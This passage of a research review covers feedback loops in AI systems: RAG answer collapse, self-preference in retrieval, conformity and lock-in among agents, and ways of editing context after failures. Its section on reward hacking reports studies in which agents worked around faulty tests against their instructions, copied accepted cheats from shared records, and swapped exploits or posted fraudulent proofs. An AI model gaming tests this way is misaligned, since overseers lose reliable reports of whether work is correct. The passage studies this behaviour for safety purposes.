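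The effect of selection on the text depends on what it favours. In Riis's comparison, publishing whatever the models typically produce gradually removes any structure that a model with a short memory couldn't reproduce, while selecting for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve some of this structure indefinitely. Variety can still fall under such selection. When Riis used Arthur Conan Doyle's stories as the starting text, a filter that favoured words with a usable continuation preserved more of the longer patterns but made the text more repetitive.

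### The RAG collapse simulations

Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith's *RAG Collapse* (August 2026) is the largest test of this loop with language models. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, a marketing firm that advises companies on their visibility in AI search (Axios, *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, 2026) and therefore has a commercial interest in the subject.

Druck and Smith used 1,019 questions. Most were entity questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and the rest were editorial questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. For each question, they collected the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model used these pages as references to answer the question ten times, then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles. The articles became references for the next round in one of three ways.

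| Design | What happens in each round | Rounds | Entity questions that ended in collapse | Editorial questions that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every reference | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original reference | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One new article joins a pool that keeps the originals, and a search step picks ten passages | 30 | 77% | 75% |

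These figures are for GPT-5.2 Chat, on 101 entity questions and 57 editorial ones. An entity question counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same entities, and an editorial question if every sampled pair of answers had the same meaning. Before the first article, 21–32% of editorial questions already met this definition, compared with 2–3% of entity questions, so the editorial results reflect a smaller change than they appear to.

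Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were run only with the Replace One design, also collapsed in most of their runs. The lowest rate was 69%, for Gemini on editorial questions. As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding any self-authored references. The answers then showed only their ordinary variation, so repeating the question did not cause the collapse.

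For the Twitch question, GPT-5.2's first ten answers named different sets of streamers. After five rounds of Replace One, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc had gone from half the answers to all of them, while Ninja, who had initially appeared in many, no longer appeared in any. The answers stayed this uniform for the rest of the run.

Druck and Smith repeated this question in nine independent runs, and different streamers remained each time. The loop removed nearly all the variety among samples within a run, but much of the variety between runs remained. They ran most other questions only once because a simulation often cost $5 or more, so it isn't clear how often runs diverge like this.

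Entities named in more of the initial answers were more likely to remain, but about 7–10% of those named in all ten had dropped out by the end. Questions with more distinct entities in the first round were somewhat less likely to collapse. This may partly reflect the strict definition of collapse, since longer lists have more chances to differ.

The simulations do not show that answers are collapsing in deployed search. Two of the designs put the new articles straight into the context, although a real search engine might never have returned them. The Search design doesn't do this, but its pool gets no new human writing. Commercial systems may also filter out near-duplicates or AI-written pages. Druck and Smith can't tell how many of the pages ChatGPT cites come from its own earlier answers, the figure that would matter most.

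### Why one article can be enough

When Druck and Smith replaced a single reference, the share of entity questions that collapsed rose from about 3% to 22.8%, even though one article made up only 10–20% of what the model read. Replacing every reference raised the share only to 28.7%.

Drift alone can't explain why ten separate answers would all match. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 50% of the time, and an article repeating that answer replaces one in five references. If every reference has equal influence, the model's average chance of giving that answer rises to 0.8 × 50% + 20% = 60%. Ten separate answers would all match it only about 0.6% of the time. For ten answers to match half the time, the model would need to give one answer about 93% of the time.

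The Search results, in which 77% of the entity questions collapsed, are even harder to explain by drift, because the originals never leave the pool. Without any preference, the pool would behave like a Pólya urn, which never loses a colour. If it began with ten different documents and gained 30 random copies, the chance that two random picks differ would fall only from 90% to about 84%.

Real answers combine several references, so these calculations are rough, but the gap is too large for drift to explain. The model must give extra weight to something, which may be whatever is already common. Druck and Smith found that entities generally appeared in more of the ten answers than of the ten references, and that the number of answers naming an entity levelled off once about five references named it. This resembles an agent that follows the majority of its notes. When the model turns such an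 answer into an article, it adds the exaggerated majority to the references.

That explanation is incomplete, because the original references also contained common entities and the answers still varied. The new article itself seems to have unusual influence. The article the model reads comes from one answer chosen at random out of ten. Chance in the early rounds would then explain why the Twitch runs ended differently, and selection would explain why each converged so quickly.

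### Do models prefer their own text?

In the round after the first replacement, self-authored references had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for AI-written originals and 7.4% for human-written ones. AI authorship alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. A detector classified about 40% of the original references for these entity questions as AI-written, yet the answers drawn from them had varied.

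Self-authored references may have been cited more often because they were better. To check this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score each reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored ones scored higher on most, especially on how directly they answered the question (a gap of 1.23 points). Druck and Smith then compared only the 193 references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The citation rate was still 38.2% for self-authored references, compared with 13.3% for originals. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate and AI authorship added nothing.

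These controls make general quality an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the model recognises its own writing. An article based on an answer that drew on all the references also summarises them and covers exactly the question asked. This makes it convenient to cite regardless of who wrote it, and a five-point scale may not capture how well it fits the question. A better test, which Druck and Smith list as future work, would be to give one model an article that another model wrote from the same references.

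Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models better at recognising their own text also favour it more when grading answers. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead tested question answering, giving GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of passages to answer from. When both passages were correct and one was the model's paraphrase of a human text, neither model showed much preference for its own version.

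The result changed when GPT-3.5 wrote the passage directly from a question and its answer. The model then preferred that passage 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on another. Llama 2 showed no consistent preference, with rates of 38% and 57%. The articles in *RAG Collapse* are much more like passages written this way than like paraphrases, so how closely an article fits the question may matter more than who wrote it. However, both models are several generations old, and this part of the study used only 100 passages.

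GPT-3.5 was influenced more by a passage's accuracy than by who wrote it. When it had to choose between its own false passage and a true human one, it followed the true one about 70% of the time. But when both were false, it favoured its own 64% of the time on one set of questions. A model may therefore be much less likely to repeat a false article it wrote if the search also finds a correct page.

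### Steady accuracy, worse search results

*RAG Collapse* leaves out questions with a single right answer, so it can't show what happens to accuracy, but the *Spiral of Silence* simulations included them. These simulations began with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four sets. Five language models, including GPT-3.5, first wrote documents from memory. In later rounds, the models answered using the documents that the search step found, and their answers were added to the collection.

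By the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 search results. The top five results grew more alike, with their Self-BLEU scores rising and then levelling off. The share of questions with a correct document in the top five fell by about 20% between the first and last rounds, but the models' own accuracy hardly changed.

Suppose the models answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. At first, the top five search results include a correct document for those 60 questions and for 20 of the 40 that the models get wrong, so the search succeeds on 80. As the models' answers accumulate, more correct documents appear for the 60, but the search already succeeded on those. For the other 20, wrong answers push the correct document out of the top five. The search then succeeds on only 60 questions, while the models still answer 60 correctly.

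The researchers observed something close to this. By the tenth round, nearly all the top results were correct for questions the models answered correctly, and nearly all were wrong for the rest. Fewer than 1% of questions changed between right and wrong from one round to the next. A better model, or a careful person, could have found some of the missing answers in the early search results but not in the later ones. Average accuracy doesn't show this loss, because the models weren't using the documents that contained those answers anyway.

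These frozen mistakes look like lock-in but don't prove it. The models might have kept failing on the same questions with only the original documents, because of what they had learned in training. Comparing their answers to these questions with answers from a run that added no generated text would help separate the two explanations.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), by researchers at the South Korean search company NAVER, is the closest recent academic work to *RAG Collapse*. The researchers took ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added AI-written pages one at a time. When AI-written pages made up half the pool, they filled 68% of the top ten results with a standard keyword ranker and 76% with a language-model ranker. When they made up two thirds of the pool, they filled about 80% with either ranker. Answer accuracy stayed between roughly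 68% and 71% throughout.

This supports the idea that search favours generated pages, but it isn't a replication. Yu and colleagues made the generated pages from random combinations of the original pages, so no answers fed back into the pool, and they didn't measure whether repeated answers became more alike. The preference may also have been reasonable, since 67% of the generated pages were correct, compared with 52% of the originals.

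### New topics and early luck

An early mistake is most likely to spread when few reliable pages exist. Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* with their RGB model. Blue and green tokens represent two good answers to a question on a new topic, and red tokens represent bad answers. The tokens move between the web, a search engine and a language model that uses the search engine. Users post some of the answers they receive on the web, which makes those answers more likely to appear again. The simulation also includes the language model's training set, so only part of this feedback runs through retrieval.

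Garetto and colleagues measure accuracy and diversity separately. Accuracy is the share of good answers. Diversity is how closely the split between blue and green answers matches the ratio of their quality, which they set at 0.5 for blue and 0.4 for green. A system that gave only the blue answer would have an accuracy of 100% and a diversity of 0.56 out of a possible 1.

Selection depends on how carefully people check what they copy. The chance that a token of a given colour passes the check is proportional to q + C, where q is its quality and C measures carelessness. Red has a quality of 0.1 and blue 0.5. With C = 0.1, a red token is one third as likely to pass as a blue one. With C = 1, it is 73% as likely.

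Garetto and colleagues compared a world without generative AI, one with moderate use, and a future in which most reused answers come from AI and users check them less. Among the answers that users copied to the web, slightly fewer were bad with moderate use than with no use. The future scenario led to about ten times as many bad answers as either of the others. The researchers chose the values and changed several settings at once, so the factor of ten is only illustrative.

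In all three scenarios, good answers eventually outnumbered bad ones, because even weak checking favours them. But in the first few months, bad answers sometimes outnumbered good ones by chance. In 30,000 simulations of the future scenario, this happened less often when the system required more sources before answering, but more users got no answer.

### When narrowing is a mistake

When a question has only one right answer, a system loses nothing by giving that answer every time. Axios uses the example of who won the 2024 Super Bowl. Narrowing does harm if the shared answer is wrong, or if there are several good answers and people would benefit from hearing more than one.

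Comparing independent runs can help distinguish agreement based on evidence from agreement by chance. The nine Twitch runs started with the same references and ended with different lists. Each list was unanimous within its own run, but that was no evidence that its streamers were the best. If every run had ended with the same list, chance would be a much less likely explanation, though the list could still reflect a fixed preference of the model or a mistake that the references share.

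Agreement between pages can also mislead customers. Ten buying guides based on one chatbot answer provide no more evidence than the answer itself, just as the agent's notes about the cache all depended on one guess.

Narrowing sometimes helps each person but harms the group. Axios describes a study by Wharton researchers in which people who used ChatGPT as a research partner had stronger ideas individually, but groups of them tended to converge on similar ones. Similarly, a shop whose guides recommend one excellent pair of headphones may serve most customers well, but some may not learn about a pair that would suit them better.

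Riis points out that the value of variety also depends on what the reader needs. Someone who wants a finished proof or a working program benefits when the failed attempts disappear, but someone still searching for an answer can learn from them. If the online shop keeps only its reports of successful repairs, an agent can find a known fix more quickly, but it won't learn that somebody already tried clearing the cache and the prices stayed wrong.

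## Lock-in among agents that read one another's outputs

A wrong note in one agent's memory misleads that agent. If a dozen agents share the memory, all of them can read the note within minutes, and each can add its own comment. The record then appears to hold many independent opinions, although all of them may come from the same note.

### Five endorsements, one observation

Suppose the cache and the nightly job are equally likely to be at fault, and one of the shop's agents finds a log line that is twice as likely to appear if the cache is broken. The odds on the cache are now 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The agent shares its note, and five other agents read it and write "agreed, it's the cache" without opening a log. The six statements rest on one observation, so the probability is still 67%. An agent that treated each statement as a separate observation would double the odds six times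 and get 64 to 1, or 98%.

The endorsements would be slightly stronger evidence if agents sometimes rejected wrong notes. If each agent endorses 95% of right notes and 90% of wrong ones, five endorsements raise the probability that a note is right from 67% to 72%. To get a second observation, somebody has to check something else, such as the nightly job's log. The newsroom two-source rule is similar, and *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that it counts independent sources, not publications. People often treat related reports as if they were independent, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) links this habit, called "correlation neglect", to the problem in language models.

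Agents can also agree without reading one another's outputs. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

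A group can hold the evidence it needs and still decide wrongly. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. After a discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Anthropic concludes that the models have learned that consensus isn't necessarily evidence but don't apply this unless prompted.

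### Naming games

Researchers often use a naming game to study how groups settle on a shared choice. In the game, agents meet in random pairs and try to pick the same word. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters. An agent gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch and remembered its last five encounters. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the 15th round.

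Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. The researchers examined this in Llama 3.1 70B agents choosing between Q and M. Agents chose M 51% of the time in their first encounter, 49% in their second and 56% in their third. The bias came from how they reacted to failure, so a test of the model with an empty memory would have missed it. After trying M and then Q without a match either time, agents went back to M in 85% of cases, but after trying Q and then M without a match, they went back to Q in only 45%.

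Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the response to every possible memory. With two words, a remembered encounter can take four forms (the agent's own word and its partner's), so memories of zero to five encounters give

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states.

For each state, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off its scores, w₁ and w₂, for the two words at the point where the answer would appear. They converted these into the probability of choosing the first word:

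P = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)),

where T is the temperature, here 0.5. If the first word scores 1 point higher, for example, the agent chooses it 88% of the time. Once they had all 1,365 probabilities, the researchers could simulate thousands of agents without running the model again. The probabilities do the job of an urn function, but they also reflect the order of past events, which an urn function ignores.

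Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Given "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same tendencies on all four models, yet Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

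Early luck mattered most in small groups, where a word with a slight lead could fill most agents' memories within a few rounds. As Flint and colleagues enlarged a GPT-4o group choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 100%. Chance stopped mattering at group sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. This complicates the use of repeated runs as a test, because a large group could reach the same answer every time due to good evidence, a preference of the model, or a bias that no agent shows when tested alone.

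In these games all the agents ran the same model and earned points for matching, so the pressure to agree may be stronger than among agents repairing a website. Settling on a letter also does no harm, since any letter would do. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups held to their choice by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it even without these added agents.

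### A temporary push with a lasting effect

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer to a direct test of lock-in. Each of 50 agents held one of two opinions. At every step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which to support, with no memory of earlier steps. Let m be the lead of the first opinion as a share of the group, so that m is 1 if everyone supports it, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if nobody does. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted the same S-shaped curve:

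P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here β is how strongly the majority influences each agent, and h is the model's own leaning towards one opinion. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, a majority for the other opinion can sustain itself. With β = 2, the boundary formula gives a maximum h of about 0.27. At that value, an agent facing an evenly split group picks its favoured opinion 74% of the time, yet a group of such agents can stay stuck on the other opinion.

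More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. On a question about how to classify gender, the researchers added 35 agents that always backed the less favoured view. The 50 ordinary agents switched to that view and kept it after the added agents were gone. On a question about renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

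The gender result fits the definition of lock-in fairly well, though an opinion is not an error in the way a wrong diagnosis is. But the agents could judge only from the list of opinions. They had to reply with only their choice, and the researchers had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could. Unlike these agents, the shop's agents can open a log file, which gives them a reason to disagree with the majority.

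### How cheating spreads

Agents may also copy one another's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade working around the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

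When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if they could see an accepted cheat, compared with 4% if they could see only honest work.

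Difficult problems might have tempted every agent in a team to cheat, which would explain some of that gap. Vaid therefore also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase came from the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This difference between models may not hold elsewhere. In work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

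A recorded cheat shows other agents a method that works and suggests that it is allowed. Vaid tested the second effect by changing only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Marking something as wrong doesn't stop it from influencing agents, as with the failed tool calls that Gumaan studied. Agents copied cheats written by another agent far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 cases compared with 11 of 84). The source shown in the record mattered less. All 84 agents copied a cheat shown as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same code shown as their own earlier attempt.

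Cheating carried over to a second problem that started with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the carry-over depended on the full conversation.

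Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, so copying doesn't explain every case. The networks ran for only five rounds and the planted agent stayed throughout, so the results show that cheating can spread but not whether it would have lasted without that agent.

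Warnings helped if they came early enough. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without the warnings. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside planted experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead. Influence is harder to measure in such cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that exchanged exploits on a message board, and suggests that most agents would have found the board only if they were already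 looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have caused less of their later cheating than it seems.

### When people are part of the loop

People can also pass a claim back to an AI system. Someone picks up a view from a chatbot and repeats it in later conversations, which the developer uses to train the next version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that are hard to change. Unlike with the five endorsements, the training step changes the model's weights, but the mistake is the same double counting.

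In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. At each step, every person combines their own measurements with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines its own with everyone else's. Each treats the other's estimate as independent, although it partly repeats what they said earlier. The AI gives each person's confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. Confidence that starts with the AI goes out to N − 1 people and comes back from all of them, so one round trip multiplies it by

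(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this factor is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. The errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. If the factor is 1 or less, the estimates converge on the truth.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, and after ten round trips an early measurement is counted about a million times. With both weights at 0.1, the factor is exactly 1. Lock-in therefore requires little trust, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The result also depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the factor would be λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

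The researchers also simulated the loop with text. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority that they consulted. The people's starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. Each round, the authority read all their opinions and broadcast a combined view, and the people revised their own. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The model's weights didn't change, so the convergence came entirely from context. Nobody received new evidence during the runs, so the simulation shows a loss of diversity but doesn't test whether the group would have resisted correction.

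The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence, partly because something else may have changed at the same time. Even a real decline would show only that people raised a narrower range of ideas with the chatbot, not that they had come to believe anything false.

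### Can a group preserve disagreement?

One reply to these results is that a better-designed group would keep its disagreements. Its agents could run different models, give their first answers in private and read only a few of the others' outputs.

A shared collection of documents can make different models' answers more alike, even though the models react differently, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral give one-sentence answers to a question about Bitcoin's future. The collection started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly between positive, neutral and negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the collection, wrote 40 answers and added one to the collection. By the end, about 90% of the collection was generated text.

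At first, Llama predicted a stable price, DeepSeek pointed to companies adopting cryptocurrencies and Mistral mentioned regulation and new digital currencies. After 60 rounds, all three gave almost the same sentence about growing adoption, regulatory decisions, market volatility and security concerns. The measured distance in meaning between their average answers fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model's 40 answers also became more alike, much as in the single-model simulations of *RAG Collapse*.

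Part of this convergence may come from the growing number of posts, regardless of who wrote them. Each model read 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and larger random samples resemble one another more closely. The models' answers might therefore have converged even if people had written every new post. A run that added only human-written posts would measure how much. Wang and colleagues consider the convergence neither good nor bad in itself, but using three different models did not prevent it.

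Private first answers would help the shop's six agents if each read a different log before seeing the note. Suppose one agent finds a line that points to the cache, and the other five find equally strong lines that point to the nightly job. The cache's line cancels one of the job's five, and the remaining four put the odds on the job at 16 to 1. Had the agents read the note first, all six might have named the cache. But the private answers have to be counted before the agents read one another's. In Vaid's teams, the first round was in effect private and two thirds of the submissions were honest, yet nearly every agent that later saw an accepted cheat copied it. Privacy also can't remove mistakes that all the agents share because they run the same model.

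Some experimental evidence supports limiting which agents read one another's outputs. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent in a team of six to spread an idea. Far fewer agents adopted the idea when it had to pass through one intermediary than when the first agent could message everyone. However, the researchers had refined the messages for the fully connected team, so messages designed for a chain might spread further. A short warning in each agent's instructions stopped nearly all adoption without changing which agents could message each other.

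Vaid's networks are weaker evidence about sparse links, because every agent had six neighbours. Cheating reached 26% of agents when neighbours were also linked to one another and 34% when the links were random, but there were too few networks to be confident of the difference. Having fewer links would also hinder the honest agents' warnings, which reached others through the same network as the cheats.

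## Removing or rewriting what the system reads back

A wrong note can mislead an agent, or others that rely on that agent, only while one of them can still read it in some form. The software around the model can remove or reword old text before the model sees it again, without retraining. But every such edit discards information the agent may need.

### Keeping only the latest turns

The simplest edit is a sliding window, which keeps the instructions and the last few turns in the context and drops everything older. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3 12B on their running-sum task. The smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate, presumably because it saw fewer of its own mistakes.

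A running sum suits a window unusually well because at each turn the model needs only the dictionary, the new word and its latest total. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window works only when the task doesn't depend on anything far back. With such a window, the shop's agent would forget which files it had changed and what it had read in the first log. It might also keep its mistake, because an agent that writes "still looks like the cache" every few steps keeps a recent copy of that claim in the window. A window also can't repair an inherited value. If the total in the latest turn is wrong, the model adds the next value to that wrong total.

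The researchers also tried keeping the history and telling the model to recheck its previous total at every turn. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

### The case for clean restarts

An agent that fails a task often tries again with the failed attempt still in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that it should clear the failure first. In Yang's Context-Contaminated Restart Model, an attempt has T steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ in any attempt that follows a failure. The chances that a whole attempt succeeds are therefore

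p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ.

The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

if failures stay in the context, and 1 − (1 − p₀)^K if the agent clears them. Clearing always wins in this model, because the model assumes that p₁ is smaller than p₀.

Yang fits the formula to a coding agent from the company Verdent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent solved 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts in the same context. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. To match the 81.2%, p₁, the chance that a retry succeeds with earlier failures in context, has to be about 11%. With eight steps per attempt, this means the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9% after a failure. The agent would then need 15 attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with three if it cleared failed attempts from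 its context.

The fit is weak evidence, however. Yang chose one free number to match one result, and didn't run the agent with its failures cleared. The problems left after the first attempt are also harder, so later attempts would do worse even in a clean context. In Yang's own data, an agent named USEagent, which started every attempt afresh, solved 33.2% of problems at the first attempt and 49.5% within five. It would have reached 86.7% if every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success. Yang's formula would give its later attempts a success rate of about 7%, even though their context contained no failed attempts. Yang attributes USEagent's shortfall to problem difficulty, which could also explain much of Verdent's.

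### Why clearing can cause more repeats

Gumaan tested clearing directly by having Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, work on 24 simulated office tasks with up to six steps each. The versions differed only in how the software handled a failed call.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message stay in the transcript | 42% | 31% | 29% |
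| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| The call stays, but the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| The software deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed step led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats. Deletion restored the context that had produced the failure, and because the model always picked the most likely next token, it usually wrote the same call again. The 80% repeat rate is close to the maximum, since the first failure in a run can't count as a repeat.

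Gumaan and Yang disagree less than this suggests, because Yang's formula concerns whether an attempt succeeds, while Gumaan's large effect is on repeated calls. Neither has shown that agents finish more tasks when they clear their failures. Yang assumed a gain in success, and Gumaan found none. Success fell from 42% to 33% in Gumaan's test, but 24 tasks are too few to establish that the drop is real.

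Whether deleting a wrong call helps also depends on how the software chooses tokens. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing a certain wrong call in a clean context. It will repeat the call in 60% of clean retries if the software draws tokens at random, and in all of them if the software always takes the most likely token. Gumaan limits the result to this second setting and expects a weaker version when there is only a little randomness. Restarting the whole attempt, as Yang proposes, also creates more points at which random sampling can change the outcome than deleting one step does.

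Gumaan's models were also all small, and the copying weakened as model size increased. An agent that solves three quarters of real software problems is far more capable, so a failed call left in its context may do less harm, and clearing the call would then help less.

Restarts can also fail when the attempts vary. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compared coding runs with and without a fresh context, with 20 attempts in each group and the same budget of 60 calls. Fresh contexts changed how the runs failed but didn't raise the success rate, and they cost more. The 38 usable failed runs contained 37 different patches (proposed changes to the code), so the agents rarely repeated themselves. Giving another agent all the failed patches, with a warning that they had failed, produced no sign of improvement either.

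A restart also has to clear the context completely. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested models that had been pressured to accept false answers and then given an ordinary reset. Of the questions Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered correctly in a clean context, it still got 85% wrong after the reset on one test and 79% on another. The weights hadn't changed, so this kind of reset must leave some of the false history in the context.

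### Describing a failure without quoting it

Gumaan prefers to replace a failed call with a description of what went wrong. For example, the software might record that the first attempt to create an event failed because an argument had the wrong format, without showing the call. In the six models whose corrective gain Gumaan measured, a failed call left in the context made the model much more likely to repeat it. Replacing the call with a description removed 76% of that increase, measured in log-probability.

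A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked slightly better still, so the benefit came from removing the attempt's wording, not from the diagnosis. When the error message quoted the failed call back to the model, as many programming tools do, the odds of a repeat roughly doubled.

The results were weaker when the model chose its own actions. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 16%, a drop that could be due to chance, and success didn't improve. A description can hide the value that the model got wrong and needs to correct. Also, 18% of this small model's actions were ordinary sentences instead of the calls the software expected, and no edit to the transcript would fix those.

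Blocking repeats as the model writes leaves the record intact. It reduced repetition more reliably, but it doesn't make the model change its approach. In one run, the model kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The model solved the most tasks when it was simply told not to repeat failed calls, although that instruction had no clear effect on repetition. Gumaan doesn't explain this result.

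Rewording is harder when the mistake is a claim. The shop's software could replace "the fault is in the cache" with "an early guess, based on one log file, was that the fault was in the cache". That is more accurate, but the model's context still mentions the cache.

### Guidance that lasts for one task

A bad stored rule can also return after someone deletes it. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and they designed a memory, Anti-Persistence, that stores no rules. It keeps the full record of each run and its result, and the agent writes new guidance for every task.

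The agent begins by looking up as many as ten similar tasks in a log of its past choices. It then picks one of four ways to use its experience. It can read old runs directly, extract useful actions from successful runs, work out a general plan from successful runs, or write warnings based on failed ones. It chooses the option with the highest score,

r + 0.5 × √(ln N / n),

where r is the option's average reward on the similar tasks, N is the number of those tasks and n is how often the agent used the option on them. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small charge if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance. Closer and more recent tasks count for more in the average. The square root favours options that the agent has rarely tried.

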